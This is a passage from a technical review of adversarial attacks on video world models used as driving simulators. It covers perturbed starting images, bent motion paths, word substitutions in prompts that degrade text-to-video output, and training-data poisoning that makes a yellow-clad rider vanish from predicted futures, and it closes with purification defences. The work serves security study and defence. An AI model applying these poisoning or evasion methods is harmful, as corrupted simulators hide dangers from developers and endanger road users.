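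BadWorld's smallest-drift objective also aims at a static video. On Matrix-Game it often produced one, yet its scores in the table are close to those for unaltered images. He et al. had noticed the same problem in a rival game model, which broke down and then produced static frames that raised its consistency scores. A successful freezing attack can therefore seem to have failed when judged by quality scores.

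Newer image-to-video models are harder to disturb. In *LETHE*, Li, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested earlier protections on a version of Wan2.1 with a perturbation limit of 16/255 (about 0.063). They found mostly local faults, with the person still somewhat recognisable. With a smaller limit, BadWorld did much more damage to Astra, which Zhu and colleagues built from Wan2.1. One possible reason is that Astra generates video in chunks, so damaged frames are fed back into the model. *Immune2V* (2026) reports that, in models that produce the whole clip at once, a standard perturbation corrupts little beyond the first frame. The encoder receives the photograph followed by blank frames, so the disturbance fades over time. But the LETHE and BadWorld tests also used different objectives and images, so they don't isolate the effect of generating video in chunks.

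Li and colleagues also found a more direct way to degrade the video. Later frames copy the appearance of the starting image through attention, which takes weighted averages of vectors that the network computes from different parts of the image. If those vectors become more alike, so do the averages, whatever the weights. Moving the vectors 20% closer to a common centre inside the network caused visible faults in people's faces. At 30%, the video broke down into blocks of colour. Their protective perturbation tries to cause the same contraction by changing the image's pixels.

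### What carries over to driving

Protecting a photograph is easier than deceiving a developer of driving systems. As *Anti-Prompt* (2026) points out, one obvious error can be enough to make a fake video unconvincing. An attacker on a simulator, however, usually needs a video that shows the wrong thing without any obvious error. BadWorld's strongest attack produces grey, noisy scenes with incoherent geometry, and a basic image-quality check should catch most of them. But a plausible red light, like the one in Guo and colleagues' example, would pass that check.

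Visible collapse could still do some harm. If a developer's system automatically discards failed videos, someone could alter the footage of a rare event so that every simulation based on it fails. The developer would then never test the driving software on that event. Counting the discarded videos from each source would reveal the attack.

Freezing is more worrying for driving. An oncoming van that stays in place looks parked, and nothing in a single frame is wrong. Freezing may be harder to achieve in a driving model that receives the positions of other road users as 3D boxes, as DriveDreamer and *HelloWorld* do, because the boxes continue to specify where the van should be. Astra and Matrix-Game have only the starting image, their own earlier frames and the user's commands (plus an optional text prompt for Astra), so they may well be easier to attack than a simulator with boxes. A driving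 model that uses only images and a route would also lack boxes to correct the van's position.

Subtler image attacks exist for robots. World-action models predict a video of the near future together with the robot's next action. *SteerTrace* (2026) adds one fixed perturbation to every camera frame in every task to steer such models towards an action the attacker has chosen. In *BadWAM* (2026), a black-box attack changes the robot's actions while the predicted video stays comparatively stable, so someone watching the video might notice nothing. Some driving systems have a similar structure. In the one *BadDreamer* describes, the planner works from the world model's internal representation of the future. A perturbation might therefore mislead the planner without degrading the video, but neither robot study tested this on a car.

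BadWorld is a white-box attack, meaning it needs the target model's weights, and its perturbed images have little effect on other models. Shen and colleagues tested this with 10 images and three camera paths. Images made for Matrix-Game lowered Astra's imaging quality from 0.553 to 0.515, but images made for Astra lowered Matrix-Game's only from 0.659 to 0.645. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the resizing needed to fit each model's resolution, which blurs a pattern that depends on exact pixels. A dashcam owner who lacks the weights of the developer's own model would probably achieve little, especially since ordinary JPEG compression removes most of the effect.

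## Attacks through the motion path and the text prompt

A motion path or a text prompt is easier to tamper with than a starting image, because it is short and developers build the model to respond to changes in it. An attacker can submit a slightly different path or sentence, watch the resulting video and try again, without seeing the model's weights. *CtrlAttack* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) did this with paths, and *T2VAttack* (Li, Min and colleagues, 2025) did it with words. Both tested general video models, not driving models.

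### Bending a path a little at a time

The models in CtrlAttack turn a still image into a video. The user marks an object and gives its position pₜ for each frame, and the model tries to move the object along that path. If an attacker shifted every position independently, the object would jitter. Xu and colleagues instead give each frame a small velocity vₜ and add the velocities up:

uₜ = v₁ + v₂ + … + vₜ

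p′ₜ = pₜ + uₜ

The displacement uₜ can become large over a clip, but it changes only by vₜ from one frame to the next. Suppose the clip has 14 frames and vₜ is always 2 pixels to the right. The object is 2 pixels off its path in the first frame, 10 in the fifth and 28 in the last. That final displacement is about 5% of the width of a 576-pixel-wide picture, but the object's movement between neighbouring frames is only 2 pixels off what the user asked for.

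Choosing 14 velocities freely means choosing 28 numbers, since each velocity has a horizontal and a vertical part. Xu and colleagues build the velocities from a few cosine waves instead. In the standard form, for 14 frames,

vₜ = a₀ + a₁ · cos(π(t − ½)/14) + a₂ · cos(2π(t − ½)/14) + …

With three terms, the attacker has only six numbers to find. The first term is the constant drift from the example. The second is a drift that reverses direction. With a₁ at 2 pixels and the other terms at zero, the object is about 9 pixels off its path halfway through and back on it in the last frame. The faster waves would mostly make the object tremble, so the attacker loses little by leaving them out.

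The smoothness seems to matter a great deal. On AnyI2V, one of the models tested, the white-box attack succeeded on 92% of videos. When Xu and colleagues let every frame change independently, this fell to 35%, and when they chose the displacements directly instead of adding up velocities, it fell to 23%. The black-box rate fell from 85% to 22% and 15%. (Their text describes the second change as the less harmful one, but their own figures show the opposite.)

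### With gradients and without

The white-box version interferes with how the model uses the user's path, without changing the path itself. In *SG-I2V* (2024), another of the models tested, the user draws a box around the object and moves the box from frame to frame. During the early denoising steps, SG-I2V compares the network's internal features inside each later box with those inside the first, and adjusts the latent until they match. The object then tends to appear where the boxes are.

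The attack shifts the grid of points at which the program samples these features. A short code for each frame sets a coarse grid of velocities, which the attack sums over time and stretches to the size of the box. For models like SG-I2V, the attack first lets the model adjust its latent normally. It then holds the latent fixed and uses gradients to find the code that most disrupts the match between frames. Success rates level off after about 60 rounds.

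Xu and colleagues don't explain how this last stage affects the video. In SG-I2V, the features inside the boxes are used only to compute the loss that adjusts the latent, so shifting them doesn't change the video unless the program adjusts the latent again. Xu and colleagues also say that their attacker may alter only the path. That isn't true of the white-box version, which requires access to the program while it runs, as does the perturbation of DriveDreamer's map and box conditions.

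The black-box version really does change only the path. The attacker generates a video with a bent path, uses a separate network to track points on the object, and computes a score J that rises as the object's motion departs from the original path. To improve the path without gradients, Xu and colleagues use natural evolution strategies. If θ stands for the cosine coefficients, each round tries m random variations and updates

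θ ← θ + η · (1/(mσ)) · Σ J(θ + σεⱼ) · εⱼ

where εⱼ is random noise, σ sets how far the trials spread and η is the step size. Take a single coefficient, a drift of 1 pixel per frame, with σ = 0.5. If the trials happen to be ε = +1 and ε = −1, the attacker generates videos with drifts of 1.5 and 0.5. Suppose they score 30 and 28. The sum is then (30 − 28)/(2 · 0.5) = 2, which is exactly the slope of the score between the two trials, so the attacker increases the drift.

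Each trial requires generating a complete video, so reducing the search from 28 numbers to six is very useful. Using gradients still produced larger deviations on all four models, and *BadWAM* reports the same advantage for attacks on robot models.

### Results on four models

Xu and colleagues used 100 videos from VIPSeg, a public collection in which annotators have outlined the objects. Three of the four victim models, SG-I2V, MOFT and AnyI2V, steer an existing generator without further training. AnyI2V also accepts other kinds of picture as its starting image. Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained the fourth, *DragAnything*, to move whole objects along a path. They got each test path from a VIPSeg video by tracking the centre of an object from the first frame through the real footage.

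The table gives the average distance between the object's path in the generated video and the path the user asked for. An attack counts as successful if this distance is any larger than in the clean video.

| Model | Clean: distance | White-box: distance | White-box: success | Black-box: distance | Black-box: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOFT | 27.8 | 33.0 | 90% | 30.2 | 83% |
| DragAnything | 26.4 | 32.7 | 94% | 29.4 | 89% |
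| SG-I2V | 26.4 | 34.9 | 91% | 29.6 | 81% |
| AnyI2V | 27.7 | 35.6 | 92% | 31.3 | 85% |

The distances increased less than the success rates might suggest. The black-box attack increased the average distance by only 9 to 13%, and the white-box attack by 19 to 32%. The videos made without an attack were not very accurate either. On its own VIPSeg test, SG-I2V had an average distance of 14.4, compared with 39.6 for the same underlying generator without path control. If the two tests are comparable, which is uncertain, even the white-box attack left SG-I2V closer to the requested path than the generator without path control.

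Under this definition, chance alone would give a success rate of about 50%, because if someone generated the same clip twice from different starting noise, the second would be further from the path about half the time. The full attack does much better, but the weakened versions scored well below 50%. That is strange for a search that tries to increase the distance, especially since the average distance rose in three of the four. Perhaps a few videos moved much further from the path while most moved slightly closer, or perhaps the team used a stricter criterion for these versions.

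The abstract reports changes within 6 for FID and 130 for FVD, but this holds only for averages over the four models. The white-box attack raised SG-I2V's FID by 12.2. The black-box attack lowered AnyI2V's FVD from 1,968 to 1,514, which would mean the attack made the videos considerably more realistic. Xu and colleagues attribute this drop to a shift to stable but incorrect motion. With 100 clips, much of the drop could also be due to chance.

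### Does following a bent path count as a failure?

The black-box attack gives the model the bent path instead of the original. If the model follows the bent path perfectly, the object ends up away from the original path and the attack counts as a success. Bending the path has no effect on a model that does not respond to the path input, so the test penalises models for following paths accurately, which is what developers want them to do.

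*GeoSCope* (Kästingschäfer, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs a street in 3D from one recorded drive, renders it from each upcoming camera position, and gives the renderings to a driving world model as a condition. Moving the requested route one metre to either side moved the generated route 0.66 metres one way and 0.75 metres the other. The paper presents this as evidence that a developer can control the model. Under CtrlAttack's definition, it would probably count as a successful attack, even though no attacker was involved.

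A test for a real weakness would also compare the attacked video with the bent path. If bending the path by 10 pixels makes the object move 50 pixels off course or turn round, the model has overreacted. If the object moves by 10 pixels, the model has worked correctly and the fault lies with whoever let the path be changed. Xu and colleagues publish only the distance from the original path, so readers can't tell from the black-box results which of these happened. The white-box results are better evidence that the model departs from its instructions, because it still receives the original path, but in those attacks the attacker has interfered with the model itself.

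Xu and colleagues give no limit in pixels on how far the paths could bend, but the DragAnything figures allow a rough estimate. If the distances are in pixels and DragAnything followed the bent path as loosely as the original, the black-box rise from 26.4 to 29.4 needs an average shift of only 3 pixels when the shift adds directly to the existing error, or √(29.4² − 26.4²) ≈ 13 pixels when it is at right angles to the error. For comparison, the constant drift of 2 pixels per frame shifts the path by 15 pixels on average. Modest bends could therefore explain the results without the model exaggerating them, though the actual bends may have been larger if the model followed them only partly.

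The point tracker is another possible source of error. *SG-I2V* mentions videos whose distance score improved because the tracker followed moving visual artifacts instead of the object. A search that uses a tracker to score hundreds of trials might likewise find videos that cause tracking errors.

The distinction matters less to a company than to a researcher, because a simulation with the wrong motion gives the wrong test result whether the model followed an altered path or failed. But the two cases need different remedies, because training a model to resist altered paths would also make it worse at following legitimate ones.

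### Changing single words in a prompt

Li and colleagues' T2VAttack degrades a text-to-video model's output by changing a word or two in the prompt, with only black-box access to the model. One goal is a video that no longer matches the original prompt, measured with ViCLIP, a network that compares videos with text. The other is a video with little motion, measured by how far the picture content moves between neighbouring frames.

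To replace words, the attack removes each word in turn, generates a video and notes how far the score falls. It then tries synonyms for the most important words and changes up to three of them, which took about 34 videos per prompt on ModelScope. To insert a word, it puts 64 random words in front of the prompt, one at a time, and keeps the one that does the most damage. Scores run from 0 to 100:

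| Model | Match: clean | Match: words replaced | Match: word inserted | Motion: clean | Motion: words replaced | Motion: word inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | 81.1 | 56.7 | 56.0 | 45.2 | 9.3 | 3.4 |
| CogVideoX | 79.8 | 52.7 | 55.1 | 83.6 | 29.3 | 20.7 |
| Open-Sora | 80.1 | 54.5 | 50.0 | 67.9 | 19.4 | 5.5 |
| HunyuanVideo | 83.0 | 58.8 | 61.6 | 72.1 | 36.6 | 42.2 |

Some of these errors would be serious in a driving simulator. When the word "diffuser" was added to the front of a prompt about a cyclist racing through a city on wet pavement, CogVideoX left out both the cyclist and the bicycle. In another prompt, changing "drinking" to "drink" made a panda disappear from a Paris café.

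These are the worst cases found by a search, not typical effects of a stray word. On ModelScope, inserting a word lowered the match by 11.9 points when the attacker tried 8 candidate words and by 25.1 when the attacker tried 64. Some of that drop may come from selecting the worst video rather than from the words themselves, because any change to a prompt gives a somewhat different video, and the worst of 64 will usually be poor. Generating 64 videos from the unaltered prompt with different starting noise, and keeping the worst, would show how much of the drop comes from selection.

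An older attack on image generators serves as a partial control. It pushes the encoded prompt away from its original value without using any output. On ModelScope it moved the encoding about as far as the inserted words did, yet it lowered the match by no more than 3.3 points on any of the four models. Randomly disturbing the text therefore does little, and an attacker has to generate and score videos to find the harmful words. This is slow. Li and colleagues report that HunyuanVideo can take 50 minutes to make one video at its highest quality, so 64 trials would take more than two days. They used two-second clips at lower settings.

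As with bent paths, it isn't always clear that the model is at fault. Li and colleagues accept that replacing "two pandas" with "two women" may not count as an attack, so they restrict replacements to close synonyms. Even so, one of their altered prompts turns a running cow into "a moo-cow lam", and odd output from such a prompt is understandable. A person would notice the prompt at once, but an automatic system that sends thousands of prompts to a generator might not.

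HunyuanVideo rewrites prompts before using them, and Li and colleagues say this neutralises the inserted words. It seems to have only weakened the attack, since the inserted word still lowered the match by 21 points and the motion by 30.

### Why the wording matters for driving generators

Cosmos 3, DriveDreamer-2 and Waymo's world model all accept text. In DriveDreamer-2, the text determines the vehicles' paths, so replacing "cuts in" with "merges" might give the car being tested more room. The video would look normal, but the test would be easier than the engineer intended. This is more useful to an attacker than a missing cyclist, and T2VAttack's scores for match and motion would barely change.

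A vague prompt can also make a model more vulnerable to other attacks. In *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines*, Rathbun, Agha and colleagues (2026) perturbed images so that Cosmos-Predict2.5, fine-tuned on robot tasks, would generate a dangerous action instead of the one in the prompt. With the usual camera position, this worked in an average of 15% of videos when the prompt was vague and 4% when it was specific. With an unfamiliar camera position, the rates were 42% and 26%. They tested robot arms and used a white-box attack on the image. If the same holds for driving, an attacker could make a perturbed starting image more effective by deleting a few details from the scene description.

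### What a driving version would have to change

A driving version of CtrlAttack would bend the car's route or the tracks of the 3D boxes. The drift would accumulate in the same way, but in metres on the road. At 12 frames per second, moving an oncoming car's box sideways by 5 centimetres per frame shifts it by 1.8 metres in three seconds, about half the width of a lane. The attacker would have to compute the boxes' positions in all six camera views from the same 3D track, because shifting pixels in one view, as CtrlAttack does, would make the views inconsistent. The attacker would also have to turn each box to match its new direction of travel and keep it from passing through other vehicles.

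The conditions also have to agree with one another. In another test, Kästingschäfer and colleagues gave their model drawings of the street from positions up to three metres off the true route, apparently chosen at random for each frame. FVD rose from 188 to 728, whereas a steady one-metre shift had raised it only to about 224. The shifts differed in size as well as smoothness, but the results suggest that a careless edit would ruin the video while a smooth, consistent one might go unnoticed. When the team trained the model on misplaced drawings, FVD in the three-metre test was only 299, so such a model might also produce better-looking video from an attacker's careless edits.

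*ICR-Drive* (2026) offers a suitable design for testing text prompts, although it tests driving software that takes spoken-style instructions, not video generators. It keeps the map, scenario and random seed fixed and changes only the wording, so any difference in driving comes from the wording. The same comparison could be run on a driving video generator, using an object detector instead of a general match score to check whether the requested vehicles are present and on the right paths.

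An attacker would need access to the generator to run any of these searches. An outsider can't submit thousands of requests to a company's private simulator, but a contractor who prepares test scenarios might be able to. An attacker without access could search on an open model such as Cosmos 3 and hope that the result also works on the private simulator. The control path can also carry a trigger for a fault that an attacker planted during training, as *BadAction* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed with Astra.

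In a closed-loop test, the effect of an attack on the motion path depends on whether it alters the route of the simulated car or that of another vehicle. Shen and colleagues had to prepare an image that would work whatever the user did next, and an attacker who adds a drift to the car's own route has a similar problem. The planner sees the car moving towards the kerb and steers back, so the displacement may never build up. The planner controls only its own car, so it cannot correct a drift added to the box of an oncoming one.

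## Poisoned training data: making a rider vanish from the predicted future

An attacker who can add clips to a model's training data doesn't need access to the model when it generates video. In *BadDreamer* (June 2026), Shuai, Xie and Zeng used edited clips to give a driving world model a backdoor, a hidden fault that stays inactive until a chosen trigger appears. Their trigger is an oncoming delivery rider in yellow, whom the model then leaves out of the future it predicts.

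VaViM, the attacked model, predicts discrete tokens one after another, as a language model predicts words, rather than using diffusion. It is included here because the experiment follows a corrupted prediction through to the car's planned path.

### How the victim predicts and plans

*VaViM and VaVAM* (Bartoccioni, Ramzi and colleagues, 2025) describes two connected models. VaViM turns each front-camera frame into 576 tokens from a visual vocabulary of 16,384. It learns the probability of each token given all the earlier ones. To generate video, it picks tokens in order, and a decoder turns them into frames.

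VaVAM adds a planner, which does use denoising. The planner starts from a random path and uses flow matching to turn it, in ten steps, into six points that cover the next three seconds. It bases these points on VaViM's internal features of the frames seen so far and on a command such as "turn left". VaViM doesn't have to generate any future frames first.

### Editing the past and leaving the future alone

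The poisoning uses windows of eight nuScenes frames, sampled at two frames per second. The model is given the first four frames as context and has to predict the last four.

1. The attacker edits an oncoming rider with a yellow helmet into the four context frames, partly by hand and partly with an image-editing model.
2. The rider's size and position change from frame to frame as a real rider's would. The attacker also matches the light to the scene, with sharp shadows in sunshine and reflections on wet roads.
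3. The four future frames stay exactly as the camera recorded them. No rider was ever there, so they show the road without him.
4. The developer unknowingly fine-tunes VaViM on a mixture of these windows and ordinary ones, with the usual training objective.

The labels look correct because in video prediction the label is the future footage, which is genuine. The planner's labels are genuine too, since VaVAM trains on the paths real drivers took. The only flaw is the jump between the fourth and fifth frames, when the rider disappears within half a second. A rider further up the road can't leave the camera's view that quickly, though one about to pass the car can.

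Shuai and colleagues used 28,130 training windows and 6,019 validation windows. They fine-tuned a small version of VaViM, with 185 million parameters, for 20 passes through the data. In the main experiment, they report that 5% of the windows were poisoned, or 1,707 per pass. (That is 6% of 28,130, so the percentage presumably refers to a larger total.)

This small share of poisoned windows can be enough because such riders are rare. Training pushes the predicted probabilities towards the frequencies in the data. If 50 clean windows show a similar rider staying in view and 1,707 poisoned windows show one vanishing, the rider vanishes in 97% of the relevant examples. An attacker would need far more poisoned windows to make ordinary cars vanish, because so many clean windows show cars staying in view.

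### What happened when the rider appeared

The table gives the results when the rider appeared in all four context frames. The rider counts as vanished if he appears in none of the four generated frames. FID and the path error measure normal performance without the rider, and lower is better for both.

| Fine-tuning data | Rider vanishes | Planner fails to slow or yield | Both | FID | Path error |
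|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% | 29.5 | 37.2 |
| 2.5% poisoned | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% | 23.1 | 33.7 |
| 5% poisoned | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% | 22.8 | 33.8 |

The unpoisoned model also lost the rider in 18.8% of cases, so the poison accounts for about 74 of the 92.5 percentage points. Some of the unpoisoned model's losses are probably forecasting errors, and in others the rider may have passed the car. Halving the dose lowered the rate by only about 6 points, so a filter that caught half of the poisoned clips would leave most of the attack's effect. Smaller doses might work too, but the experiment tested none below 2.5%.

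The number of cases behind these rates is unclear. The paper's audit lists 28 triggered validation windows for the 5% setting and 14 for the 2.5% setting, but none of the rates matches a whole number of windows out of 28 or 14. Eight of the nine rates fit a test set of 80 windows. If there were 80, the 95% interval for the joint rate of 86.2% would be about 77% to 92%. The gap between the poisoned and unpoisoned models is too wide for chance to explain, whatever the number of windows, but the gap between the 5% and 2.5% settings is less certain.

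Both poisoned models scored better than the clean one on ordinary footage, so a developer choosing by those scores would have picked a poisoned model. The difference is probably normal variation between fine-tuning runs, since there is no obvious reason for poisoning to improve a model.

The fault also affected objects other than the trigger, a rider in yellow. A rider in blue vanished in 34.2% of cases and a yellow bicycle in 39.9%. The unpoisoned model's rates for these two are not given, but both figures are about twice that model's rate for the yellow rider. A developer who tested the poisoned model on ordinary cyclists might notice too many of them disappearing. An attacker wouldn't need the yellow rider's help, because in a city where a delivery company dresses its riders in yellow, the trigger would appear every day.

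### From a vanished rider to an unsafe plan

According to Shuai and colleagues, the world model predicts a clear road and the planner then acts on that prediction. The results for the unpoisoned model fit this account. Its planner failed in about two thirds of the cases where the rider vanished from the prediction, and in only 6% of the others.

At 2.5% poisoning, the planner unexpectedly failed more often when the generated video still showed the rider than when he vanished. It failed in 83.8% of all cases, made up of 70.0% in which the rider vanished and 13.8% in which he stayed visible. Those 13.8% were all the cases in which he stayed visible, so the planner's failure rate was 100% there, compared with 81% when he vanished.

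VaVAM's design suggests an explanation. The planner uses features that VaViM computes from the context frames, where the rider is clearly visible, and never uses the generated frames. Poisoned fine-tuning changes these features so that they predict an empty road. They may then carry too little information about the rider for the planner to plan safely, even when the generated frames still include the rider. In that case, the false video and the unsafe plan are separate effects of the same corrupted features, and a developer can't infer from a correct-looking video that the planner is safe.

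The definition of an unsafe plan is also uncertain. The recorded driver never met the rider, so there is no real reaction to compare with the planner's. The test uses cases in which the car should slow, yield, stop or brake, and counts a failure if the planner keeps going. In one place, *BadDreamer* defines keeping going as a path that ends at least 1.0 forward, presumably in metres. By that definition, a car that brakes hard from 36 km/h would fail, because it needs about ten metres to stop. The swerve that the paper illustrates as the safe response would also fail. The unpoisoned planner failed only 17.5% of the time, so the rule in use was probably more lenient.

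All of these tests were open-loop. Bartoccioni and colleagues had already run VaVAM in a closed-loop simulator, NeuroNCAP, which renders new camera views as the car moves. They found that larger models and more data improved open-loop scores but did not consistently make closed-loop driving safer. A closed-loop test of the backdoor would show whether the car reacts as the rider gets closer. It might not, because the rider would appear in each new set of context frames and keep triggering the fault.

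A poisoned model used as a simulator would hide dangers from the developer. A test that starts from footage of a yellow rider would continue without him, and a planner that can't cope with riders would pass. The survey *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* calls this a "predictive safety illusion". It also warns that a single poisoned generator can produce many poisoned clips for training other software. Guo and colleagues looked for a less lasting form of this harm when they trained a detector on attacked video.

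### Compared with attacks during generation

| Attack | Access the attacker needs | How long the effect lasts | What a clean validation run can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing DriveDreamer's denoising | The running program and its gradients | One video | Nothing, because the weights are normal |
| Perturbing the starting image | The model's weights and control of the image | Every video made from that image | Nothing, for the same reason |
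| Poisoning the training data | A way to add clips to the data | Until retraining removes it | A general loss of quality, if there is one |
| Releasing a poisoned model | Control of training before release | Until retraining removes it | A general loss of quality, if there is one |

BadDreamer's attacker doesn't need access to the model's weights or gradients, but does need some control over how the developer cuts the footage into training windows. Suppose a supplier edits a rider into frames 5 to 8 of a continuous recording, and the developer cuts an eight-frame window starting at every frame. The window starting at frame 5 trains the model to predict that the rider vanishes. But the window starting at frame 1 trains it to predict that a rider appears from nowhere, and the window starting at frame 3 trains it to predict that the rider stays for another second. Shuai and colleagues avoid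 this conflict by keeping the future half of every poisoned window clean. Their attack therefore suits a contractor who prepares finished training windows better than a stranger who uploads a video.

In *When the World Lies*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who releases a poisoned world model for others to download. They tested small models used to control simulated bodies, not driving models or diffusion models. The victim trains a new controller on clean data, using the downloaded model to predict the results of each action. When the trigger appears, the model's internal state jumps to a region where the model predicts good results only for the attacker's chosen action. The controller has learned to pick that action there, although it never saw the trigger in training. On a walking task, the score fell from 961 to 42 when the trigger appeared.

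Validation on clean data also did poorly here, catching only one of four poisoned models. The other three fell within the normal range of clean models on every check. Further training on clean data did not reliably remove the backdoor. After a moderate amount, the walker scored 952 normally and 17 with the trigger. Much more aggressive training removed the difference but lowered the normal score to roughly 650 to 670.

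A backdoor can stay active after its trigger disappears. In *TrojanWorld*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a magenta ball in the scene to trigger an attack on similar control systems. When the ball was absent, the systems kept at least 98.8% of their normal performance. The team trained the fault to continue after the ball had gone, whereas in the models of Riaño and colleagues, normal behaviour returned as soon as the trigger disappeared.

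An attack during generation can also have lasting effects if the developer trains something on the output. Rathbun and colleagues altered the input images of an unpoisoned world model so that, when a trigger object was in view, its predictions collapsed after every action except one. A robot controller trained inside this model acquired a backdoor, learning to choose that action whenever it saw the object.

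### Would it work on a diffusion model?

The attack doesn't depend on tokens, so in principle it should also work on diffusion models. If the training data pair a yellow rider in the context frames with an empty road afterwards, the noise prediction with the lowest error is one that leads to an empty road. The attacker doesn't have to change the training objective. There seems to be no published test of the attack on a driving diffusion model.

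The first backdoors in diffusion models required more control. Chen, Song and Li (2023), in *TrojDiff*, put the trigger in the starting noise of an image generator. During training, they mixed some images with noise that contained a faint copy of a trigger picture δ:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · (γe + (1 − γ)δ)

With γ = 1, this is the ordinary mixing formula. With a smaller γ, the model learns to turn noise containing the trigger into images of the attacker's choice, while ordinary noise still gives ordinary images. On a dataset of faces, up to 96.9% of the triggered images belonged to the chosen class. The attacker needed to control the training procedure and, later, the starting noise, and someone who only supplies driving clips controls neither. BadDiffusion, another early attack, also altered both the noising steps and the data, according to *BackdoorDM* (2025). *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026)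 cites evidence that such backdoors keep working when the sampler or noise schedule changes.

Newer attacks on video models come closer to BadDreamer. In *BadVideo*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two text-to-video diffusion models on 1,000 clips, 200 of them poisoned. When the prompt contained a trigger, something in the background changed during the video, such as a billboard whose message turned into an insult. Human raters found the intended change in 80% to 94% of videos, and quality on ordinary prompts was close to that of a normally fine-tuned model. Further training on clean clips left the success rate above 80%. Making the poisoned clips cost about $6 in computing. Wang and colleagues ran the fine-tuning themselves but changed only its data, so this is the best evidence that poisoned clips alone can teach a diffusion model a false change over time. However, their share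 of poisoned clips was four times BadDreamer's, and their trigger was text, not an object in the scene.

Wu and colleagues attacked Astra, the flow-matching world model that Shen and colleagues also used. Their trigger is a sequence of camera movements (straight, left, straight, right), after which the video freezes. It worked in 91.0% of cases, but the attacker controlled the training, poisoned 37.5% of the data and gave the poisoned examples three times the normal weight. Triggers in the starting image, which are more like BadDreamer's rider, worked in only 26% to 69% of cases. Validation on clean data would have exposed a problem, since FVD without the trigger worsened from 345.7 to 759.1. Models with different triggers had similar scores, so much of this damage may have come from the fine-tuning rather than the backdoor.

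Many driving diffusion models also receive 3D boxes, which could help or hinder the attacker. The original nuScenes annotations have no box for a rider, so they already match the poisoned window's empty future, and the attacker wouldn't have to edit them. But if a developer later simulates a scene with a real rider and supplies the rider's box for every future frame, the backdoor would have to override that box, as a freezing attack would. Vista can continue a video without any boxes, so it would probably be an easier target.

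## Defences that clean the inputs or harden the model

As of early December 2026, no one seems to have published a test of a defence against an attack on a diffusion-based driving world model. Guo and colleagues, who attacked DriveDreamer, tested no defences and only proposed building a checker for finished videos. The evidence on defences therefore comes from related work on video classifiers, general image-to-video models, video language models, robot controllers, generators of small images, and a traffic model that produces paths instead of video. Some of these defences clean an input before it reaches the model, and others train the model so that a disturbance does less harm.

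### Cleaning an input with a generative model

Purification means processing an input to remove an adversarial perturbation before the model uses it. DiffPure, a widely used method from 2022, does this with a diffusion model. It adds a moderate amount of noise to the suspect image and then denoises it. With δ for the perturbation, the noisy image is

xₜ = √aₜ · (x₀ + δ) + √(1 − aₜ) · e

Suppose pixel values run from −1 to 1, the attacker can change each by up to 0.06, and aₜ is 0.9. The perturbation then contributes at most 0.057 to any pixel, and the noise, with a typical size of 0.32, largely hides it. A car that differed from the road by 1 still differs from it by 0.95, so the denoising can rebuild the scene around it. More noise would hide more of the perturbation, but also more of the scene.

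Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FMVP*, describe a purifier for video that replaces part of the input completely. It masks randomly chosen pixel values in every frame and fills the gaps with noise:

z₀ = m · x_adv + (1 − m) · e

Here x_adv is the attacked video, and m is 1 for a value to keep and 0 for a value to mask. A flow-matching network then predicts the velocity from z₀ to the clean video and reaches it in about ten steps. Without masking, the network can get a low error by changing almost nothing, because the attacked and clean videos are nearly identical, and this leaves the perturbation in place. With half the values missing, the network has to rebuild them from their neighbours, which breaks up a perturbation that works only as a whole. Masking 50 to 60% of the values worked best.

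Tang and colleagues also added a training term that gives coarse structure more weight than fine detail. Against a standard attack, plain flow matching repaired 79% of the clips. Adding only the extra term raised this to 80%, adding only masking raised it to 84%, and adding both raised it to 87.5%.

These tests used classifiers that recognise human actions in short clips, not world models. Robust accuracy here means the share of clips that the classifier got wrong because of the attack and got right after purification. The table averages results over two public datasets. PGD (projected gradient descent) changes each pixel by at most 8/255, and CW (Carlini–Wagner) searches for a very small change that fools the classifier. DiffHammer is an attack that takes the purifier into account.

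| Purifier | PGD | CW | DiffHammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, random sampler | 72.5% | 81.5% | 8.5% |
| DiffPure, deterministic sampler | 78.0% | 79.0% | 12.0% |
| FlowPure (flow matching without masks) | 79.0% | 80.5% | 14.0% |
| FMVP trained on PGD | 87.5% | 81.0% | 22.0% |
| FMVP trained on CW | 78.5% | 89.5% | 17.5% |
| FMVP trained without attacks | 83.5% | 85.5% | 32.0% |

The two best results, 87.5% and 89.5%, come from different versions of FMVP, each tested against the attack it was trained on. When each version was tested against the other's attack, it did about as well as FlowPure. Developers seldom know which attack to expect, so the last row is the more useful guide.

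A classifier needs only enough detail to choose among 51 or 101 actions, whereas a world model carries the details of its starting image into the video. Under the PGD attack, which could change a pixel by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255, FMVP's cleaned clips had a signal-to-noise ratio of roughly 29.5 decibels, or a typical error of about 8.5 levels. The cleaned clips were therefore no closer to the originals than the attacked ones were, but the remaining error no longer fooled the classifier. That error could still matter in a driving scene, where a distant traffic light may cover only a few pixels. If the purifier rebuilt half of them wrongly, the light could change colour even if no one had attacked the image.

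FMVP can also detect attacked clips, because the first velocity it predicts tends to be larger for them. When an attacked clip and a clean one are picked at random, the attacked clip has the larger velocity 98% of the time for PGD and 79% of the time for the fainter CW attack. Cleaning a clip takes about 1.4 seconds on a consumer graphics card, compared with 3.6 or 36 seconds for the two versions of DiffPure. A simulator that starts from one image or a short clip needs to clean its input only once per run, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle.

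### Cropping and compression

Simpler filters need no generative model. *Anti-Prompt* reports tests of three of them on two general image-to-video models, CogVideoX and LTX-Video. The perturbations in these tests protect photographs from misuse, so the person filtering the image is trying to misuse it. A developer of a driving simulator would face the same technical task, but would be removing perturbations to defend against an attack.

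The first filter cut the image to 80% of its width and height and stretched it back to full size. The second was JPEG compression at a quality setting of 60, and the third was ADVClean, a public tool for removing adversarial noise. A video language model then scored the resulting videos from 1 to 5 for faults, with 5 meaning it found none.

| Starting image | CogVideoX | LTX-Video |
|---|---|---|
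| Original | 4.58 | 4.13 |
| Perturbed | 3.25 | 3.12 |
| Perturbed, then cropped and resized | 4.05 | 3.08 |
| Perturbed, then compressed | 4.01 | 2.80 |
| Perturbed, then ADVClean | 4.00 | 3.62 |

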